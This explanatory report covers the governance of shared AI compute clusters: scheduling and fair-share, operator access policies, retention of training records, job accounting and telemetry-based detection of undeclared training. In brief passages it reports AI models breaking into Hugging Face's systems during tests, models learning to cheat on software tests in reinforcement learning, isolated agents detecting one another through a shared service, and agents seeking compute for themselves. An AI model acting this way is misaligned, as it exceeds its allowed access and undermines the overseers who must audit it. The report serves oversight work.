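# Governing shared AI compute clusters and keeping training-run records for safety review

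## What a training run on a shared cluster leaves behind

A shared cluster is a large set of linked AI chips that several people, teams or organisations use under common rules. Universities, public research programmes and cloud companies run such clusters, and AI companies run them for their own staff. Developers train large AI models on clusters because the work is far too big for one chip. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) until its outputs score well on some measure. A training run can use thousands of chips for months.

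A training run, one continuous effort to train a model, leaves files behind. Some describe the team's plan, such as the settings and the list of data. The run itself produces others, including measurements, saved copies of the half-trained model, and logs of what the model did on practice tasks. Anyone who later wants to know why the model behaves as it does, or whether its makers kept to a rule, depends on these files. Teams often delete them within weeks or months, usually to free disk space rather than to hide anything.

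The people who allocate a shared cluster's chips usually also decide what happens to its disks, so governing the cluster and keeping its records are nearly one job.

### From the queue to the disks

Users of a cluster submit jobs to a scheduler, the software that decides which job runs when and on which chips. SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide* describes a common one, Slurm. A central program keeps the queue, and a smaller program on each node (a server, often with eight AI chips) starts and monitors the work there. The cluster's operator groups the nodes into partitions, each with its own limits on who may use it, how large a job may be and how long it may run. In the guide's example, jobs can run for up to 30 minutes in a partition for quick tests and up to 16 hours in the main one. A job waits until enough nodes are free and no higher-priority job is ahead of it. Slurm then allocates the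 nodes to the user for a fixed time, and the user's script runs.

Programs and data must already be on those nodes' own disks or on a file system that all the nodes can read, because Slurm does not move the user's files there. *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on preparing training data, describes the whole process on a cluster that uses IBM's storage systems and a different scheduler. The user writes the model's settings and the names of the datasets into a short text file and submits it for review through GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code. Software copies the data from cloud storage to the shared file system, and training begins. Each time the job has processed a set number of tokens (fragments of text, often words or parts of words), it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at that moment. The system tests each checkpoint immediately and sends the scores to a database.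 A typical job there trains a small model on 64 chips in about 4.6 hours. The GitHub step also happens to help later reviewers, because it creates a dated record of who asked for what before the run starts.

### An example run

Suppose a team trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 2,048 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. The standard estimate of the work is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the weights afterwards:

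6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

*MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling machine-learning infrastructure, applies the same formula to Chinchilla, an earlier 70-billion-parameter model trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens, and gets 5.88 × 10²³. The example run uses nearly eleven times as much computation for a model of the same size.

How long does that take? Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the peak rate of an H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. No chip in a large run keeps that up, because it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips. Meta's report on its own models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 38 to 43% of peak on clusters of up to 16,384 H100s. At 40%:

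2,048 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 8.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 8.2 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 7.7 million seconds

That is about 90 days, or 4.4 million chip-hours. Meta's range would give roughly 83 to 94 days. Engineers measure the percentage of peak in two ways, counting either all the operations the chips perform or only those the model strictly needs. The 40% here is the second, stricter measure. *MLSYSIM* cites a run on 6,144 Google chips that reached 57.8% by the first measure and 46.2% by the second, partly because the chips repeated some calculations to save memory.

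The example run will be interrupted during its 90 days. Over 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned, and attributed about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. One failed chip can force the whole job to restart. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, the example run, at an eighth of Meta's size, would stop unexpectedly about once a day. The 16-hour time limit in SchedMD's example would also split the run into at least 134 separate jobs. The scheduler therefore has no single entry for the run, and somebody has to link the records of its separate jobs.

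The sum covers pretraining only. A phase of reinforcement learning follows on the same cluster, and it leaves a rather different set of files.

### What each kind of training records

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text that people chose before the run started. Shavit describes the final weights as the nearly deterministic result of the settings and the sequence of data. The settings include the random seed, the number that fixes the run's chance events. He calls the settings, the data sequence and some weights saved during the run a training transcript. It contains most of the information about how the model was produced.

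In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, or reward, is seldom exactly what the developer wants. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes most such measures as proxies, in the way that passing a set of software tests is a proxy for code that works. A model can therefore learn an unintended trick that scores well. The evidence of the trick is what the model did and the score it got, and this evidence is produced only during the run. A team that loses the record of a practice episode can't look for another copy elsewhere, as it might with a public web dataset. At best, it can run the old checkpoint on the same task again and hope for something similar.

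Training records are everything kept from a run, from either phase. The examples below belong to the invented run.

| Record | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The choices that define the run | A file giving the model's size, learning rate and random seed |
| Code | The programs that prepare data, train and score | The version of the training script in use on day 12 |
| Data list | Which data the model saw, in what order and proportions | "Share of mathematics raised at 4 trillion tokens" |
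| Metrics | Measurements taken during the run | The prediction error at every step |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of the weights at one moment | The weights after 9 trillion tokens |
| Full training state | A checkpoint plus the optimiser's internal values, random seeds and data position, from which training can resume | The files the job reloads after a chip fails on day 40 |
| Agent transcript | The step-by-step record of what a model wrote, did and received in one episode, in training or testing | Sixty commands the model ran to fix a bug, with the output of each |
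| Notes of decisions | What people changed, and why | A chat message: "error jumped, skipping this batch" |

The optimiser in the table is the part of the training program that works out how far to move each weight, and it keeps running totals for every weight, which take up a lot of space. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives the size of a checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model as 980 gigabytes, or 14 bytes per parameter, of which the weight itself normally takes two. Engineers use "checkpoint" for both the 140-gigabyte file of weights and the 980-gigabyte full state, so a reviewer who wants one may get the other. The weights alone are enough to run the model as it was when the checkpoint was saved and put questions to it, but a reviewer needs the full state to continue training from that point, perhaps with some suspect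 data left out.

### Who can see what

The operator sees job records. An example in SchedMD's guide to the Slurm scheduler lists a job's user and group, its submission, start and end times, its time limit, the number of processors and the location of the user's script. The user named the job "math", so an operator can tell that someone called phil requested 24 processors for ten minutes, but can only guess at the purpose. Administrators can often open stored files as well, though a cloud company's contract may forbid it. Keeping job records is optional, because SchedMD lists accounting among Slurm's optional plugins. Slurm also doesn't monitor work that some launching tools start over an ordinary remote login.

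A user (the person or team that runs jobs) can see their own files and logs. They may also see the names and sizes of other users' jobs in the queue, as in the guide's example, but not the contents of those jobs.

The developer is the organisation that makes the model and is responsible for it. On a rented cluster, the developer is one user among several, and the evidence is split between the operator, which has the job records, and the developer, which has nearly everything in the table. An AI company with its own cluster is operator, user and developer together, so it can see and delete all the evidence.

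An outside reviewer, such as an auditor or a research institute, starts with what the developer has published and gets more only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. A regulator sees what the law requires companies to report. Neither would learn much by watching the building because, as Shavit points out, training a model for social benefit and training one for crime use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Any judgement about which took place has to rest on internal records.

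### What a reviewer wants from the records

A reviewer may want to reconstruct what happened in an incident. This need became pressing after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, then listed what an investigation of such an event should establish, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list includes which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, and whether it tried to deceive people. Investigators can establish the last two only with complete agent transcripts.

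A reviewer reconstructing a training run also needs a history of changes, because the settings file from the first day goes out of date. While training Llama 3, Meta increased the share of non-English text and mathematical data, added newer web pages, and reduced the share of data it had come to consider low quality. It also increased the model's context length in six stages.

Finding what in training caused a behaviour is hard, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one success, in a harmless case. After launching GPT-5.1, the company found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. It later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the uses of the word. Staff then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained creature words such as "goblin" with outputs from the same tasks that did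 not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Over the course of training, the use of these words also grew almost as fast, in relative terms, in samples without the Nerdy prompt, which suggested that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

This is a company's account of its own model, and the evidence for the spread is suggestive at best. But the method is clear, and it requires old outputs with their scores and dates, sorted by task. The investigation was also slow. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November and retired the personality the following March, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Investigators always had fresh material because the habit kept appearing in newer models, but someone investigating a single break-in may not get any.

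The third kind of review checks whether a developer kept a rule. Shavit lists examples of what a rule might cover: total computation, whether the data contained code for cyberattacks, the share of training done by reinforcement learning, and scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. If a rule requires a report on any run above 10²⁵ operations, the example run falls below the threshold at 6.3 × 10²⁴. A reviewer can check that figure against the operator's job records, which should total about 4.4 million chip-hours. The records must meet a higher standard here than in the other two kinds of review. Shavit assumes a developer will break the rule if it can still appear compliant, so the records must be reliable even when the people who made them have a reason to lie.

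### Why the evidence disappears

Teams save checkpoints to recover from crashes. Once a job has safely written a newer checkpoint, it no longer needs the older one for recovery, so teams commonly keep the last few and overwrite the rest. Limited storage is another reason to delete them. If the example run saved its full state every hour and deleted nothing, it would end with about 2.1 petabytes (2,100 terabytes) of checkpoints. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) puts the file system behind Llama 3 at 240 petabytes, so these checkpoints would fill less than 1% of Meta's storage there. On a smaller cluster, they could leave no room for other users.

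Routine practices can also erase other evidence. During Llama 3's training, Meta logged every exchange between chips in a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new entries replace the oldest, and copied the contents out automatically when a job seemed to hang. This is sensible for finding faults, but detailed traces of days when nothing went wrong tend not to survive. An example in SchedMD's guide copies a program to 1,024 nodes, runs it and then deletes the copies. The user presumably still has the original, unless they have edited it since. Agent transcripts from reinforcement learning are more vulnerable to deletion than any of these records, because an episode has no further use in the run once the training program has used it to update the weights.

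An engineer recovering from a crash on day 40 of a training run wants the checkpoint saved an hour or so earlier. A reviewer a year later might want the checkpoint from just before the team changed the data on day 12. Unless somebody marked that checkpoint for keeping at the time, the clean-up script will probably have deleted it along with other old checkpoints.

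## Deciding who may use the cluster, for what, and how much

An operator who wants users to keep records needs their agreement before they start work, usually in the cluster's access policy. The same policy sets who gets chips, what they may use them for and how many they can hold at once. Five American operators publish enough of their rules to compare, and those rules differ considerably on these points.

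The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, gives outside researchers who study the safety of machine learning access to a compute cluster. Its rules for the cluster are undated but were still on its website in November 2025. The cluster seems to have shrunk, since *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes 256 Nvidia A100 chips and *CAIS Compute Cluster* lists 80. According to the latter, the Center is taking no new applications from outside, so its rules now matter mainly to existing users and as a model for others.

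Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, approved its governance guidelines on 14 June 2024 for the 2024–25 academic year. They probably still apply, since the institute's *Kempner Fellow Research Lab Policy and Student Employment Guidelines v1.2* (2026) still links to them. The institute's *Cluster Usage Policies* gives the day-to-day limits as of August 2026.

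Stanford's *Marlowe Usage Violations*, which was current in September 2026, covers Marlowe, a cluster of H100 chips. The National Research Platform's *Cluster Policies* covers a cluster that pools machines from many institutions, and we compare the version that was online in November 2025. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* is version 1.4, dated 9 December 2025. ACCESS is a US programme that gives researchers time on machines at many centres, each of which adds its own rules.

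### Who gets in, and who approves the project

Kempner's directors, investigators, fellows and students qualify for access. Other Harvard faculty can compete for time through a call for proposals, most recently in Harvard's *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Awards request for proposals*. Belonging to a Kempner lab used to be enough to run jobs, but each member must now also get Kempner's approval, according to *Kempner Institute Partitions* from FASRC, the Harvard group that runs the machines.

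At the Center for AI Safety, staff approve a project proposal, and the lead researcher can then add up to four collaborators without asking again. ACCESS delegates even more to the lead researcher, who vets everyone on the project, vouches that each account belongs to the right person, and removes people who should no longer have access. Delegating saves the operator work, but the operator may know little about the people using the cluster. The Marlowe and National Research Platform pages cover account holders' conduct and leave eligibility to other documents.

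The operators also differ on when a project needs approval. At the Center, every new project needs a new form. ACCESS users may do only work that fits their approved request. A Kempner lab with access can start ordinary jobs without asking anyone, provided the research fits the institute's mission. A committee gets involved only when the lab wants to reserve a large block of chips. The National Research Platform asks users who plan jobs on more than 50 chips to present a plan in its chat channel.

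### Dividing the time

Most operators begin with hard limits. The Center stops jobs after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer one, but it doesn't cap the number of chips. Kempner also has a two-day limit, and it caps each user at 16 chips at a time and each lab account at 96, although the same page states that it doesn't limit jobs by size. Anyone who needs more can use a queue without these caps, where more urgent work may interrupt their jobs. The example run of 2,048 chips for 90 days would need at least 45 separate jobs under a two-day limit, and would take about 31 years on 16 chips.

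Within the limits, the scheduler decides whose job goes next. Slurm's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* computes each job's priority as a weighted sum. In simplified form:

priority = (w₁ × waiting time) + (w₂ × fair-share) + (w₃ × job size) + (w₄ × partition) + …

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the operator chooses the weights. Fair-share is the factor that lowers the priority of users who have lately used more than their share. Slurm's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* defines it, for groups at the top level of the accounts, as:

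fair-share factor = 2^(−usage/share)

A group's share is the fraction of the machine the operator has promised it, and its usage is the fraction of recent work done by its jobs. A group that has used exactly its share scores 0.5.

Suppose the training team behind the example run shares its cluster with a safety team. Each team holds half the shares, but the training team has used 80% of recent cluster time and the safety team 20%.

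| | Training team | Safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recent usage | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Classic factor | 2^(−1.6) ≈ 0.33 | 2^(−0.4) ≈ 0.76 |
| Priority points, at a weight of 10,000 | about 3,300 | about 7,580 |

The weight of 10,000 comes from a sample configuration in Slurm's documentation, which gives waiting time and job size weights of 1,000 each. A training job that had waited two weeks and requested the whole machine could gain at most 2,000 points from those two factors. It would still rank below a one-chip job that the safety team had submitted to the same partition a minute earlier.

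This is fair, but it would badly delay the training run. The run's job will crash about once a day, and if the crash ends the job, its replacement must wait behind the safety team's queued jobs. Operators therefore reserve chips for large runs in advance. Slurm considers jobs with a reservation before it compares priorities, so fair-share divides only the unreserved time.

Slurm also discounts old usage, by default halving its weight every seven days. If the training team stopped and the safety team kept the machine full, their positions would be equal again in just under five days. With a 14-day half-life, it would take about nine and a half days.

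Unless operators change the settings, Slurm counts only ordinary processors toward a user's usage and ignores AI chips, so a job that takes eight AI chips and one processor core counts the same as a job that takes one core alone. At Empire AI, a cluster that ten institutions share, each AI chip has a billing weight of 12 processors, according to Arias in *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model*.

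Since version 19.05, Slurm's default has been not the classic formula but the method described in *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*, which Cox and Morrison contributed from Brigham Young University. It divides each team's share by its usage, which gives 0.625 for the training team and 2.5 for the safety team, and then ranks every user. Everyone in the safety team ranks above everyone in the training team, including a training-team member who has never run a job. The size of the gap doesn't affect the order between the teams, so usage of 51% and 49% would produce the same order, whereas the classic formula would give them almost equal factors. Some sites kept the classic formula. In *Question about fair share*, Edmon (2022) told other administrators that Harvard's cluster used it.

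Someone has to set the shares that the formula uses. Kempner gives 70% to its leading faculty and to associates who have helped pay for the cluster, 12% to graduate fellows, 11% to research fellows, 6% to the other associates, and 1% to certain undergraduates. Faculty can buy a larger share by contributing at least $300,000, but the money doesn't give them priority over other users. Nine months earlier, the Kempner Institute (2023) was giving 80% to faculty, 12% to graduate students, and 8% to fellows. Anyone who later asks why a project had to wait will need to know the split that applied at the time.

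The main alternative to fair-share, which never cuts anyone off, is a fixed quota. Under Empire AI's *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta*, a project that has used up its allocation can still run jobs, but only in low-priority queues where other jobs may interrupt them.

### Purposes that operators exclude

Most exclusions have little to do with AI. ACCESS forbids use for financial gain and awards time for open research intended for publication. Kempner users may not run jobs for other people. Stanford's local rules for Marlowe are mostly about security, and they forbid tools that let someone bypass the cluster's login checks, including remote-control features of AI coding assistants.

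Of the five, only the Center for AI Safety turns down a type of AI research because of what it might lead to. It excludes work that improves "general capabilities", such as a model's accuracy on typical tasks or its reasoning on typical problems. It also excludes work that makes models safer only by making them more capable, so a researcher can't qualify by arguing that a smarter model makes fewer mistakes.

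The example run, which trains a general-purpose model, would clearly fail the Center's test. It might pass at Kempner if it served research on intelligence, and under ACCESS if the team meant to publish.

### Reviews and breaches

The Center reviews projects in early February, June and October, just after the deadlines of the main machine-learning conferences. A project gets access for one or two of these four-month periods. To keep access, the lead researcher must send an update at each review, and staff consider the team's output when the team asks for more time. Kempner requires a short annual report. ACCESS makes users accept its rules again every 12 months, which confirms that they have seen the rules but doesn't provide any information about their work.

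Penalties are similar across these clusters. The Center suspends people who work on unapproved projects, temporarily or permanently. Kempner may cancel jobs without notice, cut a user's fair-share or withdraw access. At Stanford, staff decide case by case, and a whole project can lose access because of one member's abuse. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of ARC, Virginia Tech's computing centre, sets out the clearest sequence of penalties: staff kill the job, then formally warn the user, then suspend the account, and they may tell the user's faculty sponsor. The policy also forbids tricks to gain priority, such as submitting dummy jobs to hold a place in the queue.

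None of these four operators' rules require staff to preserve a user's files when they suspend an account. Empire AI reserves the right to remove data without notice if it detects misuse. That is understandable if the data are stolen or dangerous, but it can destroy evidence needed to investigate the misuse. A better default would be for staff to lock the account and freeze its files until someone decides whether to investigate.

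### Is purpose review worth the trouble?

Researchers could reasonably object that reviewing purposes is slow and that nobody can enforce the result.

The delay depends mostly on how much the operator asks for. Thinking Machines, an AI company, asks applicants to its *Safety Research Grants* for a one-page summary and a few details about the team, and promises to review proposals within a week of the deadline. That is a promise rather than a measured result, but a one-page form doesn't take months to review. Operators can also exempt small jobs from review, as the National Research Platform does with its threshold of 50 chips. They have less freedom to automate reviews, at least in the US, where ACCESS, following National Science Foundation policy, forbids anyone to upload proposals to unapproved AI tools.

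Enforcement is the harder problem, because an operator can usually only guess at a job's purpose from its records. Efficiency is far easier to police because software can check it. The National Research Platform, for example, expects jobs to keep their chips more than 40% busy and bans users who leave jobs sleeping. These checks would not catch a forbidden project that keeps its chips 95% busy.

The line is hard to draw even with full knowledge of a project. The Center's list of supported research includes *SPFormer*, whose subtitle describes enhancing a type of vision model, and *WebArena*, an environment "for building autonomous agents". Staff may have had good reasons for approving both, since an environment that tests agents can also expose their dangers. But someone who had only the titles and the Center's definition of general capabilities might well have rejected them.

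Purpose review is worth doing for large requests, even though it will miss a determined cheat and misjudge some honest projects, because it produces a dated statement of what the team said it would do. Without that statement, an investigator who finds a model trained on code for cyberattacks has no approved plan to compare it with. The statement is useful only if records of the actual work survive.

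### Public programmes

Governments have started to offer AI computing on a larger scale, and they review proposed uses mainly to choose among applicants. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024. According to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024), its first research themes included testing AI systems and making models more interpretable and harder to attack, but other projects could also apply. The pilot thus favoured safety work without excluding work on capabilities. In 2025 the National Science Foundation started looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre.

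The UK's AI Research Resource is a partnership between the government, its research funding agency, the universities of Cambridge and Bristol, and several hardware companies. It has separate routes for different applicants. By July 2026 its open-access call had closed, and it had added a call for cloud computing and a route for innovators. The open call used distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. This spreads the work but means that competitors judge each other.

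EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, had chosen 19 sites for its AI Factories by October 2025. The factories provide AI computing and support staff, and they give start-ups and small companies free computing time for innovation projects, with separate tracks for small trials and large-scale training. Their purpose includes supporting commercial work that ACCESS would refuse.

California's CalCompute is still a plan. SB 53, a state law enacted in September 2025, provides for a consortium to design the public cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The consortium could write a record-keeping duty into CalCompute's terms from the start, which is much easier than adding one to a cluster that already has thousands of users.

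### Inside AI companies

An AI company's own cluster has no outside applicants, but the company's teams still compete for chips. Companies rarely publish how they divide the chips. The best-known exception is OpenAI. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over four years.

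Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company's leadership had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Outsiders could not check the 20% claim because OpenAI had published neither its total computing power nor the team's usage.

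The pledge was also smaller than it sounds because its wording covered only computing power secured by July 2023, and AI companies have been growing fast. If a company's capacity doubles every year and a team keeps a fifth of the first year's capacity throughout, the team gets about 5% of the total over four years.

A company could instead give its safety team 20% of the scheduler's shares, so that the team's compute grows with the cluster. The team could still get less than 20% of the compute, because reserved training runs take priority over fair-share jobs. For anyone to check such a pledge, the company has to state what the percentage is a percentage of, whether reserved chips count, and who will publish the usage figures.

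### What users have to keep

None of the five access policies requires users to keep training records, but some require them to hand over or publish part of what those records contain.

| Operator | What users must report or publish | What the rules provide for stored files |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Research updates at review points | 500 GB per user by default, more on request |
| Kempner Institute | Annual report with links to papers, code and data; weights too for reserved projects | Users or their funders usually pay for storage |
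| Stanford (Marlowe) | Nothing listed | Nothing listed |
| National Research Platform | A plan for jobs on more than 50 chips | Users delete what they don't need; no archiving |
| ACCESS | Acknowledgement in publications | Users back up their own data |

Kempner comes closest. If the example run had used a reservation there, its final weights, code and data would eventually be public. Kempner would not require the team to keep the checkpoint from just before the data change on day 12, the agent transcripts from reinforcement learning, or anything from a failed attempt. Harvard's rules on research data, which the Kempner Institute also requires its users to follow, may cover some of these records.

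Storage limits can work against record-keeping. The Center's default limit is 500 gigabytes, but one full training state of the example model takes up 980 gigabytes. A duty to keep records would be unworkable unless the operator also provided enough space to store them.

The best time to impose such a duty is when the operator approves a large reservation. The team needs the reservation and only the operator can grant it, staff have few enough of these requests to read each one, and reviewers are most likely to ask about these runs. Kempner already attaches publication terms at that point. An operator could also specify which records the team should keep and until what date, and provide enough disk space to hold them.

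## Recording who ran what on the cluster

Once a team has told the operator what it plans to do, the operator can compare the plan with records the cluster already produces, mostly for billing and repairs. Collecting these records doesn't require anyone to open a user's code or data. They are good evidence of who used how many chips and when, but much weaker evidence of what the chips were doing.

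### Records that leave users' files closed

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues surveyed what data cloud companies already collect, using published privacy policies and interviews with six providers. The table draws mainly on their survey.

| Record | Examples | What an operator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Who is responsible for the account |
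| Job accounting and billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done |
| Chip utilisation and power | How busy each chip was, how much electricity it drew | How hard the chips worked, and perhaps at what kind of task |
| Network traffic volumes | Amounts of data moving between nodes, and in or out of the cluster | Which nodes worked together, and whether machines elsewhere may have joined in |
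| Storage access | Amounts each job read and wrote | When the job loaded data or saved large files |

Customers can fake many of their personal details, but they can hardly alter the number of chip-hours on their bill. They can change a job's pattern of power use or network traffic, though this probably slows the job down.

A "user" in Slurm is only a login name (SchedMD, *sacctmgr*), so the operator has to keep a separate register that links each login to a person, an organisation and an approved project. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest applying the stricter checks that banks use, such as finding out who ultimately owns or controls the customer. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) also wanted providers to confirm that a legal entity is behind each account, in case an AI agent tries to obtain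 computing power for itself. If agents submit jobs under a person's login, the register should identify those jobs and the person responsible.

### What Slurm's database holds

Slurm can record every job and every step within a job, according to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*. The basic entry gives the job's name, user, nodes, start and end times, and exit status, which indicates whether the job finished normally. *sacct(1)*, the manual for the command that displays these records, also lists fields for the resources Slurm allocated and the average amounts of data the job read from and wrote to disk.

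Slurm's job records depend largely on the operator's settings. One option stores no job records, and SchedMD suggests it for sites that want to enforce limits but don't care about usage. Slurm also starts to drop records if the database is unreachable for too long. If an operator resets the job numbers, two jobs can have the same number, and the `sacct` command then displays only the more recent one unless someone asks for duplicates.

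An operator can store each job's script and environment (a list of settings such as file locations). These would help a reviewer, because the script may name the file that defines the training run. But the script is the user's own code and the environment sometimes contains passwords, so the operator should tell users before turning this on.

Slurm also lets users attach a label called a workload characterisation key to each job, which makes a long run much easier to trace. The operator can restrict which labels each user may use. If the operator issues one label for each approved training run and the team puts it on every job in that run, nobody has to work out later which of a hundred or more jobs belonged together. A team could still hide a job under another label it is allowed to use, so the operator should also check the team's unlabelled and differently labelled jobs.

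### When job records disappear

By default, Slurm never deletes job records. An operator can set it to purge them after a chosen time to keep the database manageable, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* manual. Purging deletes the records permanently unless the operator has also turned on archiving, which is off by default. Unless the operator picks another location, the archive files go to a temporary directory, which many computers empty when they restart.

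Suppose the example run lasted from 1 March to 29 May 2026, and the operator purges job records after 12 months. When the retention period is set in months, Slurm purges at the start of each month, so it would delete the March jobs on 1 April 2027, the April jobs on 1 May and the May jobs on 1 June. A reviewer who arrived in mid-May 2027 would find orderly records for only the May jobs, about 1.4 million chip-hours, and could easily mistake this third of the run for the whole.

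The reviewer could catch the mistake by checking the usage totals for the team's account, which Slurm keeps separately and purges on their own schedule. Slurm also purges reservations on a separate schedule, so the record that the team had booked 2,048 chips might survive. An operator can avoid the problem by leaving purging off for job records, or by turning on archiving and choosing a permanent directory before the first purge.

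### The example run from job records alone

A reviewer with a complete set of job records can reconstruct the outline of the run. The team used 2,048 chips (256 nodes of eight) in more than 130 jobs, each limited to 16 hours. The exit statuses and the gaps between jobs show roughly when the run crashed and how long it took to restart. Multiplying each job's chips by its hours and adding the results gives a total of about 4.4 million chip-hours.

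Converting chip-hours into computation is harder. At the H100's peak rate of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips could have done at most:

4.4 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The run used 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below a reporting threshold of 10²⁵, but the job records alone can't prove it. To cross the threshold, the team would have had to keep the chips at about 63% of their peak speed for three months, whereas Meta reached 38 to 43% for Llama 3. Crossing it is therefore unlikely but can't be ruled out, because an H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and at that rate 32% of peak would be enough. Job records don't show which number format the team used, so the reviewer also needs chip measurements or the team's settings file.

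Job records also can't show whether the team trained one large model or several smaller ones in turn. The records would look the same if the team had trained on code for cyberattacks instead of ordinary text. The change of data on day 12 would leave no trace except perhaps a restart, which looks like any other. Nobody could tell from these records that the model had learned to cheat on its software tests during reinforcement learning.

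### Why separation between users matters

A job record names a login, so it is good evidence of who ran the job only if only one person could use that login. Slurm's database treats two researchers who share a login as one user. SchedMD warns that a login name should refer to the same person on every machine that reports to the database. Operators should also avoid giving a former user's login name to someone new.

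Jobs also need to be kept separate. If two teams' jobs run on the same node, the node's power and traffic readings cover both, and no one can tell which team produced a suspicious pattern. If one team can write to another's files, the person who changed a dataset may not be its owner. In 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated noticed one another through a package service they shared. An operator who looked only at job records would probably have thought the agents were working independently.

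For a large training run, the operator should assign whole nodes to one team, give each person their own login and log any connection between projects. Comparing chip activity with the job list every day also helps, because some tools start work outside Slurm, which doesn't monitor it. If a chip is busy but has no job assigned to it, the operator should find out why.

### Cloud companies as record keepers

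A university usually knows its researchers, but a cloud company may know little about a customer beyond a payment method. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who use very large amounts of AI computing, much as banks must identify theirs. Companies would report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government, and the government could also make companies refuse service. The threshold would be based on total computation, because providers can calculate it from the chip-hours they already bill for. Officials would revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

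Heim and colleagues extended the idea a year later. They wanted cloud companies to keep basic usage records, verify some of what customers told them, protect customers' models from theft, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Keeping records is the easiest of these tasks, since companies mostly just need to keep the records they already have. To verify what a customer says, a company has to ask what the work is and then check whether the measurements fit the answer.

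The proposal is weakest for companies that own their clusters or have close financial ties to a cloud company. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that such a provider has a strong incentive to help conceal a breach, and suggested whistleblower schemes and direct inspections. Those would help, but a regulator would still get most of its information from the company's own records unless it had some measurement the company didn't control.

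### Telling training from other work

Cloud companies could check customers' claims more easily if they could recognise training from the outside. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for many chips, steady use near their peak, and regular patterns of communication between them. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that distinguished AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They doubted it would do as well in practice, because researchers had mostly generated the test jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high for a system that reports customers to a regulator.

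Three studies give better evidence. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 1,404 tests on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they read nine built-in counters, including power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a power probe to a single Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter measuring a whole facility's electricity use.

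| Study | Result without disguise | Result with disguise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% detection in the hardest tests | At most eight chips at once |
| Gargiulo | 97% accuracy | Tested four kinds of disguise | One chip, with 10 million readings a second |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% detection, 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected over a day | Simulated power data |

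These methods work because training has a physical pattern that is hard to remove. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as producing answers. When many chips train together, they also alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and communication, so the whole facility's power draw rises and falls with them.

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when undeclared training is rare. If a cloud company checked 10,000 jobs, ten of which were undeclared training, and Rahman and Tajdari's rates applied to whole jobs, their classifier would find nearly all ten but wrongly flag about 306 others, so about 97% of the alarms would be false. A company can reduce the number of false alarms by checking only customers with thousands of chips, and by combining many readings of the same job. With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, a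 single facility would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combined a day's readings in a way that lowered the rate to 0.1% per run.

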